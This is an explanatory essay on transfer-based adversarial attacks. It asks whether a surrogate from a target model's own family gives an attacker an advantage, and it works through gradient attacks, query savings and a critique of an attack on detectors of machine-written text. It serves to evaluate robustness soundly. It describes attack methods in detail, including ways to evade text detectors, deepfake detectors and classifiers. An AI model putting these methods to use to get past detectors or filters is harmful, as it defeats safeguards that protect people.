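# Does a surrogate from the target's own model family give an attacker extra information?

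## Surrogate attacks, model families and what counts as a leak

A transfer attack is a way of fooling a machine-learning model without seeing inside it. The attacker takes a second model that they fully control (the surrogate), finds inputs that make it fail, and submits those inputs to the model they want to fool (the target). Many of those inputs fool both models. Developers also run transfer attacks on their own systems to estimate what an outsider could do.

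Suppose a developer tests an image filter with attacks made using a surrogate that has the same network design and training images, and seven in ten succeed. A reviewer asks whether the surrogate gave away something about the filter that a real outsider would lack. The developer answers that any competent image model would have worked just as well. Both of them would expect the seven-in-ten success rate, so it can't settle the question. On the same question, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, from attacks on a detector of machine-written text, that a surrogate from the target's own family "does not leak crucial information".

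Developers have a decent reason for using surrogates related to the target. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to testing defences, recommend starting with a surrogate as close to the defended model as possible and trained on the same data. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks classifiers of time series, repeats the advice and adds that the architecture and training settings should ideally match too. A distant surrogate can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) pointed out that a defended model may look robust only because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's. A close relative is therefore a good tool for finding weaknesses, but the reviewer wants to know whether it also gives a fair estimate of an outsider's chances.

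### How gradients produce an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Using gradients to find one is much faster than searching at random. A classifier's loss measures how far its output is from the correct answer. In training, the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust each of the model's weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss.

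Suppose a toy classifier takes grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one particular cat picture scores +1. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 4/255, or about 0.016, which is hard to see. They darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00016, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.57, from +1 to −0.57. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by about 0.016, because most of the changes would cancel out.

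Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this adding-up of tiny changes to explain why neural networks are so easy to fool. Their fast gradient sign method applies it to any network in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the loss gradient. The sign keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the full allowance, ε. With ε set to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the method raised the error rate of a simple model that classified handwritten digits as 3 or 7 from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size would be very large for a photograph but leaves digits legible.

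In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one long step can go astray. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a series of short steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step length is α, and Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has moved beyond ε back to the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran the attack with seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. Without the projection, a pixel that moved in the same direction at every step would end up 14/255 from its starting value. The projection holds it at 8/255.

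PGD is the stronger attack on a model whose gradients the attacker can read, and Carlini and colleagues warn evaluators never to rely on the one-step method alone. But an attack that works better on the surrogate does not always work better on the target. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built attacks on ResNet-50, a common image network, and tried them on VGG-16, an older network with a different design. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. A repeated version, nearly identical to PGD, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The many small steps probably overfit to ResNet-50 by exploiting quirks that VGG-16 does not share.

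Perturbation size, or how much the attacker changed the input, matters just as much. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each value shift by up to four levels. Many transfer studies allow 16/255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use 4/255 for their main tests. They consider 16/255 too large for studying transfer, because a change of that size can spoil the picture's content and so lower the accuracy of many models that share no particular weakness.

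In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that words are discrete and that the altered passage must keep its meaning. Attackers can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness, so they swap words, often using a surrogate's gradients to find which ones matter. The perturbation size is then the share of words replaced, which averaged about 7% in the main attack by Li and colleagues. They also measured changes in meaning and readability, which that share doesn't measure.

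### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with white-box access has the target's weights and gradients and can run PGD on it directly. An attacker with query access sees only the target's outputs, but can use them to adjust the attack while building it. How much this helps depends on what the target returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes systems that return only a label, confidence scores for the few likeliest labels, or a score for every label. Some attackers combine a surrogate with queries, for instance by starting from an adversarial example made on the surrogate and refining it using the target's outputs.

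A no-query attack is complete before the attacker sends anything to the target. The survey's example is a malware author who must get past a victim's scanner and has no copy of it to practise on. *ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks deepfake detectors, follows a strict version of this rule. The researchers don't use the target to optimise the attack, tune its settings or pick the final candidate, and they run it only once, at the end, to report a result. By that standard, an experimenter who tries ten finished images on the target and keeps the best one has used queries.

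An attacker's knowledge of the target is separate from their ability to query it. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge, where the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or have data distributed like the training set. A surrogate can give an attacker such knowledge without the tester noticing. If a public model was trained on data much like the target's, anyone who downloads it benefits from the overlap without seeing the data, and Suya and colleagues account for this when they classify attacks. They think the most common real attacker has plenty of roughly similar data but can't sample from the target's own distribution, and they found little research on that case. The developer with the sister model may have run a strict no-query test and still have assumed an unusually well-informed outsider.

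### Four meanings of "same family"

People call two models members of one family for at least four different reasons.

- They share an architecture, the design of the network. ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base are a small and a larger version of the vision transformer, and Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, use the first to attack the second.
- They share training data. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different designs, but the standard versions of both learned from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs.
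- They share a training method. Awad and colleagues put DenseNet121, a convolutional network, and ViT-Base through the same adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples in order to resist them. The two designs have little in common.
- One inherits the other's weights. The detector that Li and colleagues attacked began as XLM-RoBERTa-Base, a public language model, and became a detector through fine-tuning, further training that keeps most of what the weights encode.

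Most real pairs combine several of these. The two vision transformers also share their training images, and a fine-tuned model nearly always shares its parent's architecture. An old experiment by Mądry and colleagues gives an idea of how much these distinctions matter. Their target was an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked it using seven-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and varied only the model they used to build the attack.

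| Model used to build the attack | What it shares with the target | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | – | 87.3% |
| Copy with ordinary training | Architecture, data | 86.0% |
| Copy with adversarial training from a new random start | Architecture, data, training method | 64.2% |
| The target itself | Everything | 50.0% |

Both copies would ordinarily be called members of the target's family. Attacks made with one lowered the target's accuracy by 1.3 points, while attacks made with the other lowered it by 23.1. Newer defences follow the same pattern. Studying shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues found that attacks can transfer weakly between models of identical architecture when only one is robust, and more strongly between robust models of different architectures. A reviewer therefore learns very little from "we used a model from the same family" unless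 the developer specifies which relation they mean.

In the bottom row of the table, the attacker uses the target itself, which is white-box access and not a test of a related model. This attack took off 14.2 more points than the one using the closest copy. *NetGuise* (2026), a system that disguises network traffic from a censor's classifier, had a similar gap. Its success against the exact model used in training exceeded its success against separately trained models of the same architecture by 5.8–14.4%. An evaluator who counts a self-attack as a "same architecture" result will overstate how much a real surrogate helps.

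### Defining the leak

A leak is the advantage that a related surrogate gives over an unrelated one, with the attack, the perturbation size and the queries held equal:

leak = attack success rate with the related surrogate − attack success rate with the unrelated surrogate

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the target fails as the attacker intended, either by giving any wrong answer or by giving one chosen in advance. An unrelated surrogate is a model of similar quality that lacks the relation under test but ideally shares everything else with the target. To test architecture, for example, the evaluator wants a network with a different design but the same training data and training method. Quality has to match because a poor classifier can make a poor surrogate regardless of how it is related to the target. "Leak" here does not refer to the exposure of private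 training records, which NIST treats separately as a privacy compromise.

High transfer on its own does not show a leak, because attacks often transfer between unrelated models. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early explanation. A perturbation can fool a target if it points roughly the same way as the target's gradient and is large enough, and models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar gradients, whatever their design. When they compared a deep network with a much simpler one on adversarial examples that fooled both, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A recent benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses larger networks and stronger attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255, an attack called GRA fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% of images (coincidentally the same figure) and a vision transformer on 46.3%. The plain repeated attack fooled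 them on 36.5% and 7.5% from the same surrogate. Anyone who compared GRA on a model from the surrogate's family with the plain attack on an unrelated model would mistake the difference between attacks for a leak.

The toy cat classifier shows why the perturbation size must be equal as well. Suppose the attacker cannot read its weights and copies the signs from a surrogate. A related surrogate has the right sign for 90% of the pixels and an unrelated one for 80%. Wrong signs push the score back up. At 4/255, the related surrogate lowers the score by 1.25 and the unrelated one by 0.94. The picture's score started at +1, so only the related surrogate succeeds. At 3/255 both fail. At 16/255 both succeed, and so would a surrogate with only 60% of the signs right. The relation between the models is the same in all three cases, but a test on this picture would detect it only at 4/255.

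Mądry and colleagues also ran something close to the required comparison, on handwritten digits. Their robust target scored 98.8% on unaltered digits. Under 40-step PGD, it scored 96.0% when the attack came from an independently trained copy and 96.4% when it came from a network of different design, so the copy's attack was slightly stronger. Under the one-step attack, the copy's was weaker: the target scored 96.8% against it and 95.4% against the other design. The copy had no consistent advantage, but no transfer attack lowered the target's accuracy by more than about three and a half points, so a leak could have made only a small difference to these results.

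## Measuring what a surrogate reveals

An attack success rate doesn't measure how close the failed attacks came to working. In the digit experiment nearly every transfer attack failed, so a surrogate whose attacks almost worked would have scored the same as one whose attacks were never close. An evaluator can learn more from the same models by comparing their gradients, measuring how large a perturbation each surrogate's attack needs to succeed, or counting the queries each surrogate saves. For small perturbations, simple formulas relate these three measures.

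### Gradient agreement and perturbation size

Gradient agreement is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients at the same input. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out how useful gradient agreement is to an attacker in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

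Call the target's loss gradient g and the surrogate's s. If an attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the input, the target's loss rises by approximately δ · g. (Multiply the change in each pixel by the target's gradient at that pixel, then add up the results.) Suppose the perturbation can point in any direction but has a total length of at most e. With white-box access, the attacker would step straight along g and raise the loss by e‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. With only the surrogate, they step along s instead, so δ = e · s/‖s‖ and

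rise in the target's loss ≈ e · (s · g)/‖s‖ = e · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At equal size, the surrogate's attack achieves a fraction cos θ of the white-box gain. To achieve all of it, the attacker needs a perturbation 1/cos θ times as large: twice as large at a cosine of 0.5, ten times at 0.1. At zero no amount of extra size helps, and at a negative cosine the attack makes the target more accurate.

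When an evaluator compares the perturbations that two surrogates need against the same target, the length of the target's gradient cancels out. If the related surrogate has a cosine of 0.2 and the unrelated one 0.1, the related one needs half the perturbation, however fragile the target is. But success rates depend on that length. Demontis and colleagues found that models with little regularisation (a penalty on complicated fits) had larger gradients and were easier to fool than more regularised models of the same type. A high success rate may therefore be due to a fragile target rather than a surrogate that reveals much about it.

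The theory was tested on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s, with each target trained on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. The models ranged from linear classifiers to neural networks. When the surrogate's gradients agreed more closely with the target's, its perturbations looked more like the white-box ones and came closer to doing the same damage. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

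They found that strongly regularised surrogates generally produced attacks that transferred better than attacks from less regularised surrogates of the same type, even when trained on a fifth of the data. This matters when choosing the unrelated surrogate, because if the related one is more regularised, an evaluator could mistake the benefit of regularisation for a benefit of the family relation.

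### When the limit applies to each pixel

Under a per-pixel limit, ε, the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so the formula changes:

fraction of the white-box gain = Σ gᵢ · sign(sᵢ) / Σ |gᵢ|

Getting the sign right matters more on pixels where the target's gradient is large. If the surrogate has the right sign on pixels that make up a share p of the target's total gradient magnitude, the attack achieves 2p − 1 of the white-box gain. In the toy cat classifier every pixel counted equally, so the related surrogate, with 90% of the signs right, achieved 0.8 of the white-box gain, and the unrelated one, with 80%, achieved 0.6.

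An example with two pixels shows how this differs from the cosine. Let the target's gradient be (3, −1) and the surrogate's (1, 1). A white-box attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second, for a gain of 3ε + ε = 4ε. The surrogate's attack raises both, for a gain of 3ε − ε = 2ε, half the white-box gain. The cosine between the two gradients is 2/(√10 × √2), or about 0.45.

The cosine and the sign-based fraction are close here, but they don't have to be. A surrogate gradient of (10, 1) has a cosine of 0.91 with the target's but the wrong sign on the second pixel, so it still achieves only half the gain. A surrogate gradient of (1, −1) has a slightly lower cosine, 0.89, but achieves all of the gain. An evaluator who tests with per-pixel limits should report the sign-based fraction as well as the cosine.

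Wang and colleagues, in their work on shared vulnerabilities, object to the cosine for a different reason, which is that it counts every pixel even though many pixels barely affect robust models. They replace each gradient with a map that marks a pixel +1 or −1 if the model is sensitive to it and 0 if it isn't, and then take the cosine between maps. By this measure, ordinary classifiers had almost no similarity to one another. For defences with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, they build a similar map by adding random noise to the image and recording where the output stays sensitive to the noise.

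### Converting agreement into queries

An attacker with query access can estimate the target's gradient without any surrogate. They nudge the input in a random direction, see how much the target's loss changes, and repeat. Averaging the directions, each weighted by the change it caused, gives a rough gradient. It is very rough at first, because a random direction in a space of D dimensions has an expected squared cosine of only 1/D with the true gradient. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, give the approximate result for q random directions:

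expected squared cosine ≈ q/(D + q − 1)

When q is much smaller than D, this is close to q/D. A surrogate with cosine a gives a squared cosine of a² without any queries, so it gives the attacker about as much as a²D queries would.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. At a cosine of 0.1, a surrogate is worth 0.01 × 3,072, or about 31 queries. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 numbers, so a cosine of 0.05 is worth about 376 queries. The same cosine looks almost useless by the perturbation formula, because the perturbation would have to be twenty times the white-box size. Both results are correct, because in so many dimensions a weakly aligned direction is far from the true gradient but would still take many queries to find by guessing.

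Squaring the cosine also magnifies differences between surrogates. On the larger image, a related surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 is worth about 1,505 queries. If an unrelated surrogate has a cosine of 0.05, the family relation is worth about 1,129 queries for each gradient estimate.

Cheng and colleagues built an attack that combines the surrogate's gradient with queries to the target. It draws random directions biased towards the surrogate's gradient, and the bias is stronger when that gradient matches the target's more closely. Once the surrogate's gradient is worth roughly twice the number of queries planned for a step, the attack uses that gradient alone. With 50 queries per step on the larger image, this happens when the cosine similarity between the two gradients is only about 0.026.

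*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) points out that how much an attacker should rely on the surrogate's gradient depends on the target's gradient, which the attacker doesn't know. Cheng and colleagues therefore estimate the cosine between the two gradients. They query the target on the current image and again after a small step along the surrogate's gradient, which gives the slope in that direction. Ten more queries in random directions give an estimate of the target gradient's length, typically within about a fifth. Dividing the slope by this length gives the cosine. Demontis and colleagues note that nobody can measure gradient agreement directly without access to the target, but a reviewer who can see the target's precise scores could use this method to check a developer's figure without seeing the weights.

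In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues attacked three image classifiers with and without gradients from ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed up to 10,000 queries per photograph. At least 97% of the attacks succeeded in every case, so they differed in the average number of queries per success.

| Target | Queries without the surrogate | Queries with the surrogate | Saving |
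|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 61% |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 56% |
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 43% |

The related target had the largest percentage saving, as one would expect if a shared architecture leaks information. But this experiment varied the target, not the surrogate, and the targets also differ in how hard they are to attack. To measure a leak, an evaluator would attack ResNet-50 twice, once with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and once with an unrelated surrogate of similar quality, and compare the number of queries used.

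The exchange rate applies to one gradient estimate, and agreement can change during an attack. Against Inception-v3, the ResNet-152 gradient was most useful at the start and became less useful as the image moved away from the original. A cosine measured on unaltered images will therefore overstate how many queries the surrogate saves later in the attack. The rate also doesn't depend on the cosine's sign. An attacker who can query the target can discover that the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way and reverse it, but without queries the attack fails.

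Most importantly, the rate depends on the attacker guessing naively. Cheng and colleagues also tried random directions that changed the picture in coarse blocks, which left 7,500 dimensions to search instead of about 270,000. Against Inception-v3, this cut the average without a surrogate from 1,309 queries to 910. Adding the surrogate then saved 261 queries, down from 564, because the attacker's guesses without it had improved, not because the surrogate was any worse.

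Against a target with a randomised defence, which makes its answers noisy, attacks that relied on queries alone succeeded only 19.5% of the time. Adding a surrogate's smoothed gradient raised this to 60.4%. A query also reveals less when the target returns only a label. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adapts the combination of queries and a surrogate to such targets, and the squared cosine of the estimated gradient again affects how quickly the attack converges. The simple a²D figure doesn't apply to either noisy or label-only targets.

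### Where the linear picture fails

All of these formulas assume that the target's loss changes linearly with the perturbation. Demontis and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for small perturbations or for models whose loss curves only gently. It is less reasonable when the perturbation formula predicts a large perturbation. At a cosine of 0.05, for example, the formula predicts a perturbation twenty times the size a white-box attack needs, and at that distance the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss.

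Curvature matters on the surrogate's side too. A complicated surrogate can have a bumpy loss surface, and an attack may settle on a bump that the target doesn't share. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), which adjusts a surrogate before attacking with it, found that the adjusted surrogate's attacks ended in flatter regions of the loss, which earlier work had linked to better transfer. Attacks computed on a smooth surrogate can even work better than attacks computed with the target's own gradients, which is impossible in the linear picture because no cosine exceeds 1. Demontis and colleagues saw this when they attacked models by corrupting their training data, and they note that others had seen it with adversarial examples.

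The cosine between the two models' gradients is even less informative for text. Attacks on tokens, the word pieces a language model reads, typically use gradients only as guidance, as Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues note in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026). Suppose an attacker may replace three words in a passage. The surrogate helps if it picks out words that matter to the target and replacements that push the target toward an error. Two models could agree on those words even if their gradients have a low cosine over the thousands of numbers that represent the whole passage. For a text detector, it makes more sense to apply the surrogate's swaps to the target, record how far the target's score moves, and compare that with the change from the best swaps the evaluator can find using the target itself.

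An average can also be misleading even when the formulas work perfectly. Suppose the mean cosine over a test set is 0.1. If every image has a cosine of 0.1, the attacker always needs ten times the white-box perturbation. If one image in five has a cosine of 0.5 and the rest have zero, the attacker needs only twice the white-box perturbation on those images and makes no progress on the others. The second case is far more dangerous at small perturbation sizes, and its average squared cosine is five times as high. An evaluator should publish the mean, the spread across inputs, and confidence intervals.

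Averages are still useful for shortlisting surrogates, though they don't replace running the attack. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses average gradient cosines to assemble a diverse group of surrogates, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) selects surrogates by the similarity of their internal representations.

### Fixed size, smallest size or queries

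Once the evaluator runs the attack, they have to choose what to count. For example, the toy cat picture's score starts at +1, and the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero depends on how many signs the attacker gets right.

| Source of the attack | Fraction of white-box gain | Smallest successful size | Succeeds at 3/255? | At 4/255? | At 16/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1.0 | 2.6/255 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
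| Related surrogate | 0.8 | 3.2/255 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated surrogate | 0.6 | 4.3/255 | No | No | Yes |

Measuring the smallest perturbation that succeeds distinguishes the two surrogates without depending on a chosen size limit. The unrelated surrogate needs a perturbation a third larger, which is the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. Checking for success at a fixed limit distinguishes them only if that limit is between 3.2 and 4.3.

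Over many pictures, the success rate rises gradually with the size limit, but the choice of limit can still decide the result. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack three ordinary classifiers. Their most transferable attack succeeded 71.9% of the time on average at a limit of 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. The success rate at a single limit is informative when that limit reflects a practical threshold, such as the largest change a human moderator would miss, and when the results are well away from 0% and 100%. Testing several limits and plotting the curve removes most of the risk of an unlucky choice.

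In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon compare surrogates using the whole curve of success rate against distortion. Distortion is the typical change to each colour value, on the scale from 0 to 255. They build an attack on the surrogate and move the image in that attack's direction until the target fails. They then score each surrogate. A score of 1 means that it did as well as the best of four white-box attacks, and 0 means that it did as well as the best of three attacks that used no surrogate, only 2,000 queries to a target that returned labels. For one target, white-box attacks reached 50% success at a distortion of 0.19, while the label-only attacks needed 9.7.

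The study tested 48 image models on 100 photographs. Among surrogates whose architecture differed from the target's, a random choice scored −0.16 on average under the most transferable attack, and the best choice scored 0.52. Surrogates with similar architectures usually did better, scoring near 0.7 within some families, but there were exceptions. Attacks from ConViT models, for example, worked very well on Twins models, which have a very different design. For a given target, the leading surrogate typically did best on only about 60% of the images.

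A surrogate that scores slightly below zero has still nearly matched an attack that used 2,000 queries, and it needed only a few, because the attacker just follows a fixed direction until the target fails. The score also compares average distortions, which a few very large values can dominate. For one photograph, the best surrogate needed a distortion of 5.6 and the worst needed 87.8, which is enough to ruin the picture. It would be useful to report the median as well.

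The median also works when some inputs never fail. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tried to reverse the direction of motion output by networks wired like a fruit fly's visual system. With the highest-contrast patterns, no perturbation up to the maximum of 0.5 reversed the output of any of the ten networks tested. The average smallest perturbation size is then undefined, but the evaluator can still report how many inputs failed within the limit.

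Dhawan's transfer results show the danger of mixing these measures. When each perturbation had the smallest size that fooled its own surrogate, 15% transferred between fly networks and 29% between conventional networks of equal size. When all perturbations had the same size, 61% transferred between fly networks and 50% between conventional ones. Gradients agreed more among the fly networks (mean cosine 0.14) than among the conventional ones (−0.08), yet the fly networks had no consistent advantage in transfer. The percentages are uncertain because there were only six pairings of conventional networks. But the first method has a general problem, because scaling perturbations to their surrogates gives different surrogates different perturbation sizes, and a leak has to be measured at equal sizes. A measure based on the smallest size has to use the smallest one that fools the target.

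Finding that size requires querying the target repeatedly. This is fine as a laboratory measurement, but the result is not the success rate of a no-query attack. To measure how often an outsider with one try would succeed, the evaluator should fix the size in advance and count successes.

The number of queries is the natural measure when the outsider can keep trying and will probably succeed eventually. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, success rates were near 100%, so comparing them alone would have missed savings of hundreds of queries. The query count should still be reported with the success rate, because researchers usually average over successful attacks only. When Cheng and colleagues made their attack rely heavily on the surrogate regardless of how well it agreed with the target, under a per-pixel limit, the average query count for Inception-v3 rose only from 1,565 to 1,578,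 but the success rate fell from 94.4% to 85.4%.

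## Fixing the attacker's access, and the experiment that reported no leak

The choice of surrogate matters less when an attacker can query the target. The attacker can see from the target's answers which attempts worked, so attacks using two different surrogates can have the same success rate even if one surrogate reveals much more than the other. An evaluator therefore has to fix the attacker's access before comparing surrogates, and a finding of "no leak" holds only for that level of access.

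Li and colleagues found that a same-family surrogate reveals nothing crucial, based on four variants of an attack, all of which could query the target. The version of their paper published in July 2025 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, contains the same claim and results.

The GREATER system trains an attacker and a detector of machine-written text side by side. The attacker edits machine-written passages to pass as human-written, and the detector learns to catch the edited versions. The researchers measured the attack's strength on a separate detector, an ordinary fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Base.

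### How the attack works

The surrogate, normally the language model RoBERTa-Large, helps choose which tokens (words or parts of words) to change and suggests replacements. The attack has four steps.

1. The surrogate processes the passage and produces a list of numbers for each word. A small ranking network turns each list into a score for how much that word matters to the verdict.
2. For each high-scoring word, the attack nudges the surrogate's internal representation in a direction that strongly changes the surrogate's own verdict. The surrogate then converts the result back into likely words, and the attack keeps those with the same part of speech as the original.
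3. The attack replaces the top-ranked word and queries the target. If the target still labels the passage machine-written, the attack replaces the next word as well. It stops when the target is fooled or when it has changed 30% of the words.
4. After a success, the attack puts the original words back one at a time and queries the target each time. If the target is still fooled, the original word stays.

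Step 4 makes the edits less conspicuous without affecting the success rate. When Li and colleagues left the step out, the attack needed 31.32 queries on average and changed 11.28% of the words. With it, the attack needed 62.63 queries and changed 7.26%. Both versions succeeded 96.58% of the time.

In step 3, the target's answers don't affect which word comes next or what replaces it. They only tell the attacker when to stop. But a detector's answers also influenced the attack earlier, while the ranking network was learning. The network's training minimised a weighted sum of two penalties:

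L = λ · L_adv + (1 − λ) · L_imp

L_imp is the average squared gap between the network's score for each word and the size of the surrogate's gradient at that word. Minimising it trains the network to predict which words most affect the surrogate's output. L_adv is −log P, where P is the probability that the detector assigns to "human" for the edited passage. It is 2.30 when that probability is 10% and 0.11 when it is 90%. Minimising L_adv trains the network to choose words that affect the detector's output.

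Li and colleagues set the detector's weight, λ, to only 0.05, but the two penalties can differ greatly in size, so we can't tell from λ how much each one influenced the network. The detector that supplied these probabilities was the one GREATER was training, and it too started out as XLM-RoBERTa-Base, so the attack's ranking network had already learned from a close relative of the target before the attack sent its first query.

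### Four nearly identical results

To test whether the surrogate's family matters, Li and colleagues replaced RoBERTa-Large with GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. They also varied the surrogate's training data, which gave four combinations of model and data. The data came from either SemEval, a contest in detecting machine-written text, or a collection called M4. The target had learned from the SemEval data.

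| Surrogate | Training data | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | SemEval | 96.58% | 7.26% | 62.63 |
| RoBERTa-Large | M4 | 95.72% | 7.33% | 65.77 |
| GPT-2 | SemEval | 96.17% | 7.29% | 65.60 |
| GPT-2 | M4 | 96.36% | 7.27% | 63.80 |

Averaged over the two datasets, attacks succeeded 96.15% of the time with RoBERTa-Large as the surrogate and 96.27% with GPT-2. The estimated leak from the model family is therefore −0.12 points, very slightly favouring the unrelated surrogate. Averaged over the two surrogates, the success rate was 96.38% with SemEval data and 96.04% with M4 data, an advantage of about 0.3 points for sharing the target's data. That advantage was inconsistent, because SemEval data raised RoBERTa-Large's success rate by 0.86 points but lowered GPT-2's by 0.19.

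The test set had 500 machine-written passages, and the success rate covers those that the target correctly flagged before the attack. The whole range of results in the table, from 95.72% to 96.58%, therefore comes to about four passages. For two attacks that each succeed about 96% of the time on 500 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.962 × 0.038 / 500) ≈ ±2.4 points

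On SemEval data, RoBERTa-Large's advantage was 0.41 points, and the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from −2.0 to 2.8 points. This range treats the two sets of results as independent. A passage-by-passage comparison might narrow it, but Li and colleagues give only totals. GPT-2's attack failed on only 3.83% of passages, so a leak of 2.8 points would eliminate nearly three-quarters of its failures. The results can't rule out a leak of that size. An evaluator who wants to show that there is no leak has to say in advance how small a difference counts as none.

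With success rates this high, even a perfect surrogate could have raised them by only about four percentage points. In the same paper, the usual attack succeeded 62.17% of the time against a detector hardened with CERT-ED, a defence based on random deletions from the text, and 46.08% of the time against GREATER's own detector. Repeating the four-way comparison on either detector would have been much more informative, because the success rate had more room to rise.

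Li and colleagues report only one result for each combination, so chance differences between training runs are another source of uncertainty. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such differences can be large. The researchers trained a model to rewrite passages so that detectors would take them for human writing, then hardened a detector with 200 of its outputs. This cut the rewriter's success rate to 11.0%, but another rewriter of the same kind succeeded 71.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to randomness in training. Even if GREATER's attacks vary much less, one run per surrogate is too few.

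### How queries can hide a leak

Suppose a detector gives a 200-word passage a score of +1 and labels it machine-written while the score is above zero. Each word replacement from a related surrogate lowers the score by 0.04, and each from an unrelated surrogate lowers it by 0.025. The attacker may replace up to 60 words, or 30% of the passage.

With queries, the attacker can keep making replacements until the score reaches zero, which takes 25 replacements with the related surrogate and 40 with the unrelated one. Both attacks succeed, so the success rates show no leak. Without queries, the attacker has to guess when to stop. If they stop after 30 replacements, the score is −0.2 with the related surrogate and +0.25 with the unrelated one, so only the attack with the related surrogate succeeds. The related surrogate still helps an attacker who has queries, because the attack needs 15 fewer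 of them. This is an example of the exchange between surrogates and queries described earlier.

A leak of this kind should therefore show up in GREATER's query counts, but it doesn't. The average was 64.2 queries with RoBERTa-Large and 64.7 with GPT-2. This is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion because the query counts, unlike the success rates, were far from their limit.

Average query counts can be misleading when success rates differ. When words were chosen at random, the attack succeeded only 75.77% of the time but used an average of 53.22 queries, fewer than the full attack, probably because the hardest passages dropped out of the average. This effect should matter little in the four-way comparison, where the success rates were almost equal.

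A bigger problem is that the ranking network may have made the two surrogates more alike before the search began. After the first of the network's six training rounds, the attack succeeded 77.04% of the time, barely better than choosing words at random, but after the sixth it succeeded 96.58% of the time. Nearly all the benefit of ranking therefore came from the later rounds, when the network was still learning from both the surrogate's gradients and the other detector's answers.

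Li and colleagues don't report a version trained without those answers, so we can't tell which source mattered more. If the answers mattered most, replacing RoBERTa-Large with GPT-2 would change little, even if a related surrogate would be very useful to an attacker without them. A comparison of surrogates should keep the target and its close relatives out of the attack's training unless the attacker being studied would also have access to them.

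The surrogate's suggested replacements also mattered, since using ordinary synonyms instead lowered the success rate to 80.89%. But a model may suggest good replacements because it predicts English well, not because it resembles the target. RoBERTa-Large and GPT-2 could be equally good at suggesting replacements even if one of them gave the attacker much better information about the detector's weaknesses.

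Given these objections, the experiment shows only that the choice between RoBERTa-Large and GPT-2 made little difference when the attacker could query this detector dozens of times per passage and had a ranking network trained with help from a similar detector.

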